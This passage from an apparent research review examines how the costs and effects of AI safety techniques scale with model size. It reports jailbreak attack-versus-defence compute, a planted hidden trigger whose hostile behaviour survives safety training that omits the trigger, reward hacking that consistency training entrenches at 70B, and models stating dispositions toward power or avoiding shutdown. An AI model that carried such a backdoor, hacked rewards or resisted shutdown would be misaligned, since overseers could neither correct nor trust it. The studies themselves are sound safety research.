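The most direct check is to fit the curve without the largest models and then predict their results. Zhao and Ren recommend this, along with running several seeds and checking whether the errors drift in one direction as scale grows. The test is fair only if the held-out models are about as far beyond the fitted ones as the real target is. When Li and colleagues predicted the loss of a 6.4B-parameter model, the error was 0.06% if the largest model in the fit had 5.4B parameters, and ten times larger if it had 1.9B.

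In the four-model example, fitting each curve to the three smallest models and predicting the 32B one gives:

| Curve | Predicted effect at 32B | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off | −1.8 | −0.5 |
| Straight line | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Speeds up | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The curve that speeds up predicts best, although the straight line had the best fit to all four models. A single measurement with an error of about 0.6 points is weak evidence. It counts somewhat against the curve that levels off, but a forecaster who used it to choose among the curves would mostly be following noise.

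Researchers have tried this remedy on the effects of techniques as well as on raw scores. Ruan and colleagues tested their chain-of-thought curves on held-out models, and Lourie and colleagues did the same with normalisation layers, but neither chain-of-thought nor normalisation is an alignment technique.

Registering a forecast means publishing it before anyone trains or tests the larger model. This stops the forecaster from choosing the curve after seeing the answer, though it doesn't make the curve more accurate. Ruan and colleagues registered forecasts for chain of thought when they published their equations. For raw scores, Hu and colleagues predicted a 2.4B model's result on a programming test before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024). They also found some tasks whose curves no standard formula fits.

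Another remedy is to average the predictions of several curves. In the example, the average of the three curves crosses zero at about 50 billion parameters, almost the same as the line alone. The average hides the more useful fact that reasonable curves put the crossover anywhere from 38 to 150 billion. Averaging works best when the curves err in opposite directions, and a forecaster can't count on that when every curve assumes there is no break ahead. No one appears to have tested averaging on the crossover of an alignment technique.

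### Getting a signal from models below the floor

When small models score near zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by sampling answers until the model got one right and counting the attempts. This takes a lot of compute when a model needs thousands of attempts.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by an adjustable amount. They start with a worked solution to each problem and show the model part of it, either the opening portion or the whole text with some words masked out. A hint level $H$ runs from 0, the original test, to 1, the full solution, with the answer itself reworded out of the opening portion. The accuracy of each model rises smoothly with $H$, even for models that score almost nothing without help. They then fit one surface to all the models and hint levels:

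$$S(x,H) = \max\left(F,\; L+\frac{A-L}{1+e^{-(\beta_1x+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of scale, $F$ is the floor, and $L$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. Above the floor, a full hint is worth $\beta_2/\beta_1$ factors of ten in scale. To forecast the original test, they set $H$ to 0 and $x$ to the size of the larger model.

The hinted forecast was compared with an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the unhinted scores of the same small models. On tests of school mathematics, competition mathematics and very hard expert questions, the hinted forecast had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, against 21 for the ordinary fit. The hinted forecast was closer in 17 of 19 comparisons. The ordinary fit did worst at predicting a 32B Qwen2.5 model's score on competition mathematics. From the two smallest models in the family, it predicted a score near 100%,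 but the true score was 12%. Its error was 88.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the hinted forecast. The main comparison leaves out tests on which every model already scored above zero, so it concentrates on cases where the ordinary fit had little information.

Two kinds of hint, showing the opening of the solution and masking out words, gave different forecasts when the forecast covered more than a tenfold increase in compute. One was too high and the other too low, and averaging them worked well. For one family, van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model given the solution influences each word the weaker model writes. Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs, they predicted the school mathematics score of a model with a thousand times as much compute, 25.9%, to within 3 points. The average error across nine choices of which small models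 to fit was 3.3 points with several seeds at most sizes and 10.2 points with one seed.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tune small models on the task instead of giving them hints. The sudden rise in scores then appears in less capable models, and more fine-tuning data moves it to even weaker ones. A forecaster can fit a curve to how the rise shifts with the amount of data, then work back to predict how a larger model would score with no fine-tuning.

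Researchers have tested hints and fine-tuning of this kind only on raw scores, and van Adrichem and colleagues say they did not explore safety evaluations. Using either method to forecast a crossover would mean fitting one surface with the technique and another without it, and the hints or fine-tuning could interfere with the comparison. A worked solution supplies some of the reasoning that chain-of-thought prompting is meant to draw out, so the prompting might help a hinted model less than an unhinted one. Fine-tuning on the task could similarly interfere with alignment techniques that also fine-tune the model, such as training with human feedback, because both change the same parameters and the second round of training may undo part of the first.

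## Measuring the cost of reaching a safety target

The forecasts so far hold the technique constant. Every model gets the same prompt, the same data filter or the same number of training examples, and the forecaster records how much the score changes. A developer may instead have to meet the same safety requirement at every model size, for instance that no more than 5% of answers may be harmful. The amount of training needed to meet it, called the burden, then varies.

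Both measurements come from the same data. Let $v(N,D)$ be the rate of bad answers from a model of size $N$ after $D$ training examples. Fixing $D$ and comparing $v(N,D)$ with $v(N,0)$ gives the effect size. Fixing a tolerated rate $\varepsilon$ and solving for $D$ gives the burden:

$$B(N) = \min\{D : v(N,D)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose training on 500 examples reduces a 1B model's rate of bad answers from 40% to 20%, and a 30B model's from 40% to 8%. The effect size at this dose is 20 percentage points for the small model and 32 for the large one. If the tolerated rate is 10%, the large model's burden is under 500 examples and the small model's is over 500. Finding out how far over requires training the small model further.

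Canale lists two alternatives to counting examples. One is the number of distinct failures found by a fixed red-teaming procedure, which deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour. The other is how much capability the model loses in reaching the target. The number of examples depends on the training recipe, a failure count leaves out whatever the red team misses, and the measured capability loss depends on which tests the developer runs. The target also needs side conditions, such as a limit on how many harmless requests the model may refuse, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

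### The size at which a technique becomes affordable

Canale models the burden as a power law,

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha},$$

which is a straight line with slope $\alpha$ when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling the model's size multiplies the burden by $2^{\alpha}$, which is 1.4 for an exponent of 0.5, 2 for an exponent of 1, and 2.8 for an exponent of 1.5.

Now suppose the developer sets aside a fixed share of the pretraining compute for safety. In a family where every model reads the same text, pretraining compute is proportional to the number of parameters, so the budget is $cN$. The developer can afford the technique when $aN^{\alpha}\le cN$, or equivalently when $N^{1-\alpha}\ge a/c$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, this holds above the size

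$$N^* = \left(\frac{a}{c}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1, the inequality flips, and the same formula gives the size above which the technique takes a larger share of compute than the developer can spare. If $\alpha$ is exactly 1, the technique takes the same share at every size, so the developer can spare enough compute for it at every size or at none.

This affordability crossover differs from the scale where the effect size passes zero, because a technique can reduce bad answers at every size and still cost too much on small models. If a technique makes small models worse, no amount of it will bring them to the target, so the power law can describe only the sizes where the technique works.

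The threshold of 1 depends on how the budget grows. A developer who gives larger models more text to train on, as Rathi and Radford did, has a budget that grows roughly as $N^2$. A burden measured in compute will then eventually fit within the budget if it grows with any exponent below 2. Forecasters therefore have to state how both the budget and the burden grow.

The estimate of $N^*$ is very sensitive to its inputs when $\alpha$ is close to 1. Halving the budget multiplies $N^*$ by 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, by 32 when it is 0.8, and by 1,024 when it is 0.9. Errors in $a$ affect $N^*$ in the same way.

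Fitting the line also takes some care because researchers rarely observe a burden exactly. Some models meet the target before any training, so their burden is zero and has no logarithm. Others never meet it, so the researcher knows only that their burden exceeds the largest dose. For the rest, testing at intervals shows only that the burden lies between two checkpoints. Dropping the models that never meet the target would understate the burden for weak models. Canale instead fits the line to these ranges by maximum likelihood, which keeps failed runs in the fit as burdens above the largest dose.

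### Attack and defence costs from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

The most extensive public data on this kind of cost concern robustness, a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone deliberately alters its input. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. They turned most of the models into classifiers, which decide, for instance, whether an email is spam or which of two replies is less harmful. These tasks were easy enough for even the smallest models. The 7.6M model classified 98% of the spam test correctly, whereas only the models of 3B and above scored over 90%, before any attack, on a test of refusing harmful requests.

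The measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack. Without any defence, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, the rate rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters.

The defence was adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs labelled with the right answers. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. The defender needs compute for both the training and the search for new attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute in total, since each round uses more compute on a larger model.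 In the notation above, the burden falls with model size when counted in examples and rises when counted in compute.

For each model size, Howe and colleagues then plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has put into training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its own to keep the same success rate. The slope was below 1 at every size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 41% more compute to offset a doubling by the defender. When both sides double their compute, attacks succeed more often, so attackers currently have the advantage.

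The lines also shifted with model size, so attacks on larger models took more compute for the same amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues say that if this shift continues, attack will eventually need more compute than defence. They don't estimate the size at which this would happen or give an interval, and the forecast extrapolates a trend measured only up to 11.6 billion parameters. Reaching that point would also be a very strong result for the defender, because they count the attacker's compute for a single input and the defender's for the whole training run. Past that point, one attempt with a 2% chance of working would take more compute than the entire defence.

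The forecast could change in either direction. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, and for one such variation, models of any size failed to gain reliable protection. But more efficient ways of finding attacked examples already exist, and Howe and colleagues think they might make the slopes more favourable to the defender.

### Higher attack costs without much more safety

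Rising costs for the attacker are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, a paper from June, measured how much compute three kinds of attack used before half of a set of 200 harmful requests had succeeded. They compared three sizes of the Qwen2.5 chat models, all with the same alignment method. Costs are in trillions of FLOPs:

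| Attack | Cost at 0.5B | Cost at 3B | Cost at 7B | Success within ten tries, 0.5B | Success within ten tries, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-heavy | 20 | 174 | 400 | 99% | 73% |
| Uses a helper model | 16 | 34 | 39 | 99% | 97% |
| Cheap | 8 | 13 | 23 | 99% | 94% |

The compute-heavy attack needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. The low-compute attack needed only 2.8 times as much, but it still succeeded on 94% of requests at 7B.

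Much of the 20-fold increase comes from model size alone. The 7B model has 14 times the parameters of the 0.5B one, so each query takes about 14 times as much compute, whether or not the larger model resists attacks any better. The total for the low-compute attack rises more slowly, partly because it includes a judge model that stays at 8B throughout. Success rates are a better measure of how much the extra size improved safety, and they barely changed for two of the three attacks.

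An attacker can choose among methods, so the compute needed to break a model is set by whichever successful method uses the least. Howe and colleagues observed their shift with a compute-heavy attack, and a forecast based on it may not hold for attacks that use less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared a 4B model with and without a further round of safety training. The training raised the compute needed for the low-compute attack from 21 to 25 trillion FLOPs, but it also raised the compute-heavy attack's success rate within ten tries from 36% to 67%. Whether the technique helped at this size therefore depends on the measure. The comparison of sizes covers only three models and relies on an automated judge, which can err in either direction.

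### An exponent for adversarial training

In October 2026, Canale, an independent researcher working alone, published what appear to be the first direct measurements of burden. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Its main protection against wishful analysis is that Canale publicly registered the plan, code and decision rule before looking at the outcomes.

For the first measurement, Canale used data that Howe and colleagues released on eight sizes of Pythia spam classifier, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs at each size. The burden is the compute used for defence until the attack success rate falls to 10% or less and stays there at the next checkpoint, with ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. All 16 runs met this target. The fitted exponent is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78.

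The compute needed for the defence therefore grew by a factor of about 33 while the models grew by a factor of about 340. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell as $N^{-0.40}$, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to about 0.03% for the largest.

If a developer is willing to use 0.01% of pretraining compute on this defence, a third of what the largest model needed, the formula gives a crossover near 37 billion parameters. The share of compute needed has to fall by a factor of 30 from the smallest model's 0.3%, which takes a model $30^{1/0.40}$, or about 4,900, times larger. If the smallest model's share stays fixed, the two ends of the exponent's interval give crossovers of about 3 billion and 39 trillion parameters.

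The lower end of that range conflicts with the data, because the 2.6B model needed about 0.03%, not 0.01%. A fitted line pivots around the middle of its data, so it is more realistic to hold the share fixed at about 150 million parameters. This gives a range of about 7 billion to 3.4 trillion parameters. The two ends still differ by a factor of about 500, even though this calculation treats the power law as exact.

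The exponent was fairly stable under the checks Canale had registered. Changing the target to 5% or 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, respectively, and leaving out any one model size gave values from 0.55 to 0.66. When the largest model was left out of the fit, its cost still fell within the fit's 95% prediction interval. Three other classification tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although the interval for one of them was too wide to draw a conclusion.

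A more serious problem is that the training recipe varied with model size. To use similar compute at every size, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds of training and the largest 5, and strengthened the training attack gradually over those rounds. Small models therefore trained against weak attacks for many rounds. Canale points out that this probably inflated their cost and made the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes shared one recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the varying recipe lowered the overall exponent.

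The exponent also applies to only one training method. When Howe and colleagues trained the same models against a weaker attack, none reached the 10% target with any amount of compute they tried, so that method has no affordability crossover for this target within the sizes tested.

### Four risks on models from 0.5B to 72B

For the second measurement, Canale ran the training, using the same recipe on seven base Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. The procedure adds a small set of new parameters to each model, about 0.3% of the total at 72B, and trains only those. This kept the cost of the whole project, including the development runs, to about $360 in rented computing.

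The study covers three visible risks and one hidden one. The visible risks are sycophancy, false answers on TruthfulQA, and stated dispositions. The test counts sycophancy as agreement with a view the user has just stated, and stated dispositions are answers that favour things like gaining power or wealth or avoiding shutdown. Every question had two possible answers. The burden is the number of training examples needed for the rate of bad answers to meet the target at two checkpoints in a row, with the MMLU score within 2 points of its starting value. Compute per example is proportional to model size, so the exponent for how compute scales with model size is 1 higher than the exponent for examples.

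Under Canale's rule, a risk is classed as "scaling helps" only if its whole interval lies below 0.9, and as "alignment debt" only if the whole interval lies above 1.1. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because the rule adjusts for testing several risks at once.

| Risk | Bad-answer rate before training, 0.5B to 72B | Target | Exponent in compute | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
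| False answers | 53% falling to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | Between 37% and 48% | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 61% rising to 96% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

Correcting false answers took about the same total compute at every model size (an exponent of −0.05), because larger models needed proportionally fewer examples. For dispositions, doubling the model's size raised the compute by about 40%.

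A forecaster should measure how many examples it takes to correct a problem separately from how severe the problem is in untrained models. Untrained models became much more sycophantic as they grew, yet correcting them took roughly the same number of examples up to 7B and fewer at 14B and 32B. A forecaster who looked only at the untrained models would probably expect sycophancy to get harder to fix with size.

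To plant a hidden risk, Canale trained five chat models, from 0.5B to 14B, to give a hostile reply whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and then tried to remove the behaviour with further safety training. When the safety training data included the marker, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every size. When the data left it out, as they would if the developer didn't know about it, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Most of those runs give only a lower limit on the burden, so there is no usable exponent. The planted behaviour was stored in frozen parameters that the safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it harder to remove than a behaviour learned in the ordinary way.

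### Why fits on small models are too hopeful

An exponent fitted over a range of sizes is an average, and the average can hide a rising trend. Suppose a technique has to correct two kinds of failure. Common ones cost $10\sqrt{N}$ units of compute and subtle ones cost $N^{1.2}$, with $N$ in billions of parameters:

| Size | Common failures | Subtle failures | Total | Local slope | Total per billion parameters |
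|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.56 | 11.0 |
| 10B | 32 | 16 | 47 | 0.73 | 4.7 |
| 100B | 100 | 251 | 351 | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| 1,000B | 316 | 3,981 | 4,297 | 1.15 | 4.3 |

A researcher who tests models of 1B, 3.2B and 10B gets an excellent straight-line fit with a slope of 0.64. Extended to 1,000B, the line predicts a burden of about 870 units, a fifth of the true burden. If the developer allows 4 units per billion parameters, the line predicts that the technique will stay within that limit at every scale above about 15B. The true burden is within the limit only between about 22B and 600B.

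Canale proves that the error always runs in this direction when the burden is a sum of power laws. If part $r$ of the burden is $a_rN^{\alpha_r}$ and makes up a share $w_r$ of the total, the local slope of the total is the weighted average

$$\alpha_{\text{local}} = \sum_r w_r\alpha_r.$$

As the model grows, the parts with higher exponents take a larger share, and the average moves towards them. The rate at which it rises is the weighted variance of the exponents,

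$$\frac{d\,\alpha_{\text{local}}}{d\ln N} = \sum_r w_r(\alpha_r-\alpha_{\text{local}})^2 \ge 0.$$

A variance is never negative, so the local slope never falls as models get larger. A least-squares slope is an average of the local slopes between the smallest and largest models in the fit, so it can't exceed the slope at the largest one. It also underestimates the slope at every larger size, unless all the exponents are equal. The part of the cost with the highest exponent eventually dominates, however small it was at first.

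Undetected failures make this worse because they don't appear in the fit. Canale illustrates this with a simulation of four invented risks. A fit on the failures visible at small sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, but the fastest-growing visible risk has an exponent of 1.15 and the undetected one has 1.30. Nobody has measured a real undetected risk in this way.

The argument assumes that the total burden is the sum of its parts and that no part levels off or disappears as models grow. Either assumption can fail. In the Qwen2.5 study, training against false answers also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Correcting both should therefore be a smaller burden than the sum of the two. If a kind of failure vanishes in larger models, a fit on small models will be too pessimistic about the larger ones.

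Canale therefore recommends reporting the slope between each pair of neighbouring sizes along with the overall fit. Rising slopes suggest that the overall exponent is too low for larger models. Under the mixture assumption, a finding that burden outgrows the budget can safely be extrapolated, but a finding that it stays just below the budget is provisional.

### Slopes that approach 1 at the largest sizes

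The local slopes in the Qwen2.5 study do rise with model size. For false answers, the exponent is −0.05 over all seven sizes, 0.18 from 3B upwards and 0.63 from 7B upwards. For dispositions, the corresponding exponents are 0.48, 0.71 and 0.59. Fits that allow the curve to bend estimate the slope at 72B as 1.15 for false answers, with an interval from 0.04 to 2.34, and 0.99 for dispositions. Canale had registered the test for a bend but not these fits, and calls them exploratory.

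"Scaling helps" therefore describes the range as a whole, but most of the advantage comes from the small end. With an exponent of 0.48, a developer who halves the share of compute set aside for the technique needs a model 3.8 times larger before the technique fits again. With an exponent of 0.99, the technique takes almost the same share at every size, so a forecast of the crossover has no practical meaning.

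### A target relative to where the model starts

The result for false answers has a second weakness. Before any training, the 0.5B model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the 72B model 12%, so the large model needed to improve by only 2 percentage points to reach the 10% target. Its burden is small because it started close to the target, and the training may be no more efficient on the large model than on the small one.

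Canale checked this with a relative target, under which every model must halve its own starting rate. The exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 under the original target, read the same way, to 0.57 (interval 0.10 to 1.00), which changes the verdict from "scaling helps" to "undetermined". The exponent for dispositions, whose starting rate hardly changes with model size, went from 0.48 to 0.44, and the exponent for sycophancy also stayed about the same.

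Whether to use the absolute or the relative target depends on what the forecast is for. A developer who has to meet an absolute standard can count the better starting point as a saving. A researcher who wants to know whether the technique works better on large models should use the relative target, because the absolute one mixes the technique's effect with the baseline's improvement.

### A jump at 72B that disappeared

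The registered plan allowed only one run at 72B for each risk, because that size is expensive. For sycophancy, that run hovered around the target and met it only after 2,048 to 4,096 examples, far more than the next smaller models needed. The slope between 32B and 72B was 4.1. Under the mixture argument, this would have looked like a clear case of the burden starting to grow faster than the model.

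Canale then ran two more seeds at 72B, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, like the 14B and 32B models. The overall exponent barely changed, but the exponent from 7B upwards fell from 1.22 to 0.93 and the apparent bend disappeared. The result for sycophancy remains undetermined. Canale added the seeds after seeing the results, reports this as a deviation from the plan, and keeps 0.89 as the official figure.

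Rising slopes can thus come from a real mixture or from one unlucky run at the largest size, and running more seeds at that size can distinguish the two. More seeds can't correct for the choice of test questions, because the 2,000 sycophancy items come from only 55 questions that every run shares. Accounting for that choice widens the interval to between 0.30 and 1.49.

### The same test on Qwen3

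Canale also registered a repeat of the false-answer and disposition measurements on the Qwen3 base models, in five sizes from 0.6B to 14B, with the same code and targets. The exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions, compared with −0.41 and 0.43 for Qwen2.5 over the same range of sizes. The verdict for both measurements was again "scaling helps". Canale didn't repeat the sycophancy test because only three of the five models were competent enough at the task.

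On Qwen3, the result for false answers is stronger than the result for dispositions. It held without the smallest model and under the relative target, where it had failed on Qwen2.5. The result for dispositions depends on the 0.6B model, which never met the target because the corrective training damaged its general ability. Without that model, the exponent is 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20, so the disposition burden may be growing about as fast as the models themselves. The same person ran the repeat with the same code, on a second family from the same developer, so it may have missed errors that a different team would catch.

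All these exponents cover only the compute spent on corrective training. From 3B upwards, testing the models took between 45% and 71% of the computing time, and the study excludes the work of finding the failures. If testing were included and its share stayed the same at every size, total compute would be about 1.8 to 3.4 times the training compute. With the disposition exponent of 0.48, that would move the affordability crossover to a model roughly 3 to 11 times larger.

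## Thresholds that move when the training recipe changes

Howe and colleagues changed their training recipe as their models grew, and Canale warned that this had probably distorted the exponent. Crossover scales also depend on the recipe. New recipes have moved published thresholds by a factor of about six in one case and perhaps a hundred in another.

### Instruction tuning: harmful at 8B, then helpful at 8B

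Instruction tuning is further training on a mixture of language tasks, each phrased as an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence. It should also teach the model to follow instructions for tasks outside the mixture. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google built an instruction-tuned model called FLAN. They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters of similar tasks and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one kind of task, they left its whole cluster out of training.

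Tuning on about 40 tasks substantially raised the scores of models with 68B and 137B parameters and lowered those of models with 422M, 2B and 8B. The scores come from three kinds of task left out of the training: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and common-sense reasoning. The crossover therefore lay somewhere between 8B and 68B, and no model between those sizes was tested.

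The FLAN paper suggests that learning 40 tasks filled a small model's whole capacity, while a large model had room left to learn to follow instructions in general. The training recipe could also be the cause. The paper gives one training setup for all its models, 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens at a single learning rate. That is about 246 million tokens, or one token for every 1.7 parameters in the smallest model and one for every 560 in the largest. If that was too much training for a 422M model, or the learning rate was wrong for it, the result would look the same as a lack of capacity.

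A year later, Chung, Hou and colleagues, also at Google, tried a new recipe in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. They tuned PaLM models of 8B, 62B and 540B and T5 models from 80M to 11B, and every model's average score on their held-out benchmarks rose. The 8B PaLM model gained roughly 15 points, compared with about 9 for the 540B model.

The training mixture had grown from about 40 tasks to 1,836, and it now combined prompts with no examples, prompts with a few worked examples, and prompts with the reasoning written out. The models and benchmarks had also changed. If small models had failed in 2021 only because 40 tasks filled their capacity, about 45 times as many tasks should have made them do worse, so the result counts against that explanation.

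How far the threshold moved depends on which models are compared. Between the model behind FLAN and PaLM, both ordinary left-to-right text predictors, it fell from above 8B parameters to below 8B. If T5 is included, it fell below 80M, a drop of at least a hundredfold. But T5 learned by filling gaps in text and on average did no better than guessing before tuning, so almost any training on questions and answers would have helped it. The 8B comparison is more reliable, although it still changes the model family along with the recipe.

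*The Flan Collection* (2023) isolates the effect of the recipe by running ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, on T5 models of a fixed size, 3B. Mixing prompt styles added at least 2 points in every setting, including tests that use only one style. Balancing the tasks and enriching the data also proved important. The full recipe beat earlier ones by between 3 and more than 17 points, depending on the test. Differences that large could easily turn a moderate harm into a benefit. The ablations don't show which ingredient matters most for a 400M or an 8B model, so they can't identify which change moved the threshold.

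The FLAN results gave an early hint that the threshold depends on the training recipe. As the training data grew from one cluster of tasks to seven, the average score on unseen tasks kept rising without levelling off. A forecaster who fitted a curve to FLAN's five model sizes would have concluded that instruction tuning needs tens of billions of parameters to help, which was accurate for 40 tasks but wrong for 1,836.

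### Moral self-correction: 22B, then 3.8B

Some techniques, such as moral self-correction, need no training. The user simply asks the model, in the prompt, to avoid bias or other harm in its answer. In 2023, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using models of seven sizes from 810M to 52B parameters. They posed questions that invite a stereotyped answer in three formats: the question alone, the question with a request to avoid bias, and the question with that request plus an instruction to reason first. They reported that the ability emerged at 22B and typically improved with size and with more training on human feedback.

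Ganguli and colleagues proposed that the technique depends on the ability to follow instructions and to understand concepts such as stereotyping. Both abilities can come from training as well as from model size, so the threshold should fall as training improves.

In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024), Liu, Xue and colleagues tested open models on social stereotypes and found that a 3.8B model, about a sixth the size of the earlier threshold, corrected itself well. They credit the model's safety training. They also found that small models are worse than large ones at understanding social norms and explaining their own reasoning, so size still matters.

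The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Ganguli and colleagues measured one Anthropic family with its own human-feedback training, while the 3.8B model came from Microsoft's Phi family, which also gained early from chain of thought. The pretraining data, safety training and prompt wording all differed. Any of these could explain the sixfold drop, and neither study can separate their effects. Researchers could do so by giving several sizes of one family the same amount of safety training, then a different amount, and repeating the test. Until then, 22B is a fair figure for one family and recipe, but not a reliable general minimum.

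### Inoculation midtraining: tuned at 120B, tested at 30B and 550B

The thresholds for instruction tuning and self-correction moved when different researchers came back to them later. A mismatch between recipe and size can also appear within a single study. Developers often have to train on data that teaches something useful and something harmful together. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to make a model keep only the useful part. Their procedure, on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, has four steps:

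1. They generated about 300 million tokens of documents showing AI systems that misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode and behave well outside it. A new token, which the model has never seen before, marks the mode.
2. They trained an unfinished model on these documents and an equal amount of text that it had already seen, and then on 200,000 ordinary conversations. This extra stage between pretraining and the final training is called midtraining.
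3. They fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations full of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt that places the model in quarantine mode.
4. They tested the model without the token, to see whether the bad behaviour stayed behind in the quarantine mode.

The results at the three sizes were:

| Size | Settings tuned at this size? | Dangerous advice | Six broader tests of misalignment |
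|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | No | No consistent reduction | No consistent reduction |
| 120B | Yes | 49% down to 21% | 41% down to 17% |
| 550B | No | No notable reduction | Clear reduction |

The benefit peaks at exactly the model size where the researchers chose the amount and type of data, which may be why the technique appears to help only in a middle range of sizes. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that model size is probably not the main factor, and that settings chosen for one size may fail at another, even within a model family.

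They had good evidence that the settings matter. At 120B, they trained nine models, each on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of quarantine documents. With 10 million, the technique did little. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million, at 26% for dangerous advice and 19% on the broader tests. At 1.8 billion, it rose again to 38% and 26%. They speculate that a model trained on too many of these documents retains the misbehaviour better than the condition attached to it.

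All three sizes received 300 million tokens, which may have been the wrong amount for some of them. If the best amount grows in proportion to model size, it would be about 75 million tokens at 30B and 1.4 billion at 550B. The 550B model would then have received less than a quarter of what it needed, equivalent to about 65 million tokens at 120B. That is between an amount that did little at 120B and one that worked (100 million), which fits the mixed result at 550B. The 30B model would have received four times too much, equivalent to 1.2 billion tokens at 120B. The technique still worked at that amount, though less well, so too many tokens probably can't explain the whole failure at 30B. Proportional growth is also a guess, and Canale's results on other techniques suggest that the number of examples needed stays flat or falls with size.

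The threshold also depends on the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, a simpler method that skips the midtraining and tells the model during the harmful fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice. At 120B, inoculation prompting did better than inoculation midtraining on dangerous advice and about equally well on the broader tests. Inoculation midtraining has a large positive effect at 120B compared with no intervention, but it has not shown a crossover against inoculation prompting at any of the three sizes.

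Some models were trained on documents in which the quarantine mode involved only harmless behaviour, such as steering every conversation towards baking. These documents reduced misalignment less than the documents about unsafe behaviour did at 120B, but about as much at 550B. The benefit at 550B may therefore be a side effect of having a special mode, rather than a result of the lesson the documents were written to teach.

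### Consistency training: ten runs at 70B

In the next case, by contrast, a technique often helped small models but seemed to harm large ones. Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself. In one version, the model writes several answers to a question and is then trained to give the one in which it was most confident. This requires no human labels, so it is cheap. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines what happens when the model already has a bad habit.

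They deliberately fine-tuned open models of 7B to 70B to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied consistency training and measured the change. Two of the habits gave striking results. Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that passes only the known tests. Emergent misalignment means that narrow training, here on risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For the five methods that generate their own training answers:

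| Habit | Runs at 7B–20B in which it decreased | Runs at 70B in which it decreased | Average change at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0 of 10 | +23.0 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | 10 of 10 | −22.2 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out reward hacking more coherently, so the behavior survives training that pushes the model to agree with itself. The Llama results alone support a change in the methods' effect with model size. The same five methods reduced reward hacking by 16 points on the 8B base model and by 15 on its instruction-tuned version. A straight line from the 8B results to the 70B result crosses zero at about 19B, although two sizes are too few to estimate the error.

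The ten runs at 70B are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. If each run independently had a 58% chance of reducing reward hacking, all ten would fail about once in 6,000 attempts. But the researchers used only one random seed at 70B, and the ten runs came from applying five methods to just two misaligned models. If a run's outcome depends mainly on the model it starts from, the study has only two observations at 70B, and both would fail by luck about 18% of the time. Two successes on emergent misalignment would happen by luck 37% of the time. Africa and Mani call the 70B results exploratory, which seems right.

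The training recipe also changed with model size. The researchers trained the 70B models with a lower learning rate and more passes over the data to keep training stable. One appendix lists 10 passes for reward hacking at 70B and 5 for smaller models, and another lists 20 and 3. The extra passes may have made the habit stronger, and a stronger habit could resist consistency training at any model size. The data can't distinguish this from a real effect of scale. Training an 8B model with the 70B recipe would be a quick test, since one fine-tuning run at 8B takes about 20 minutes.

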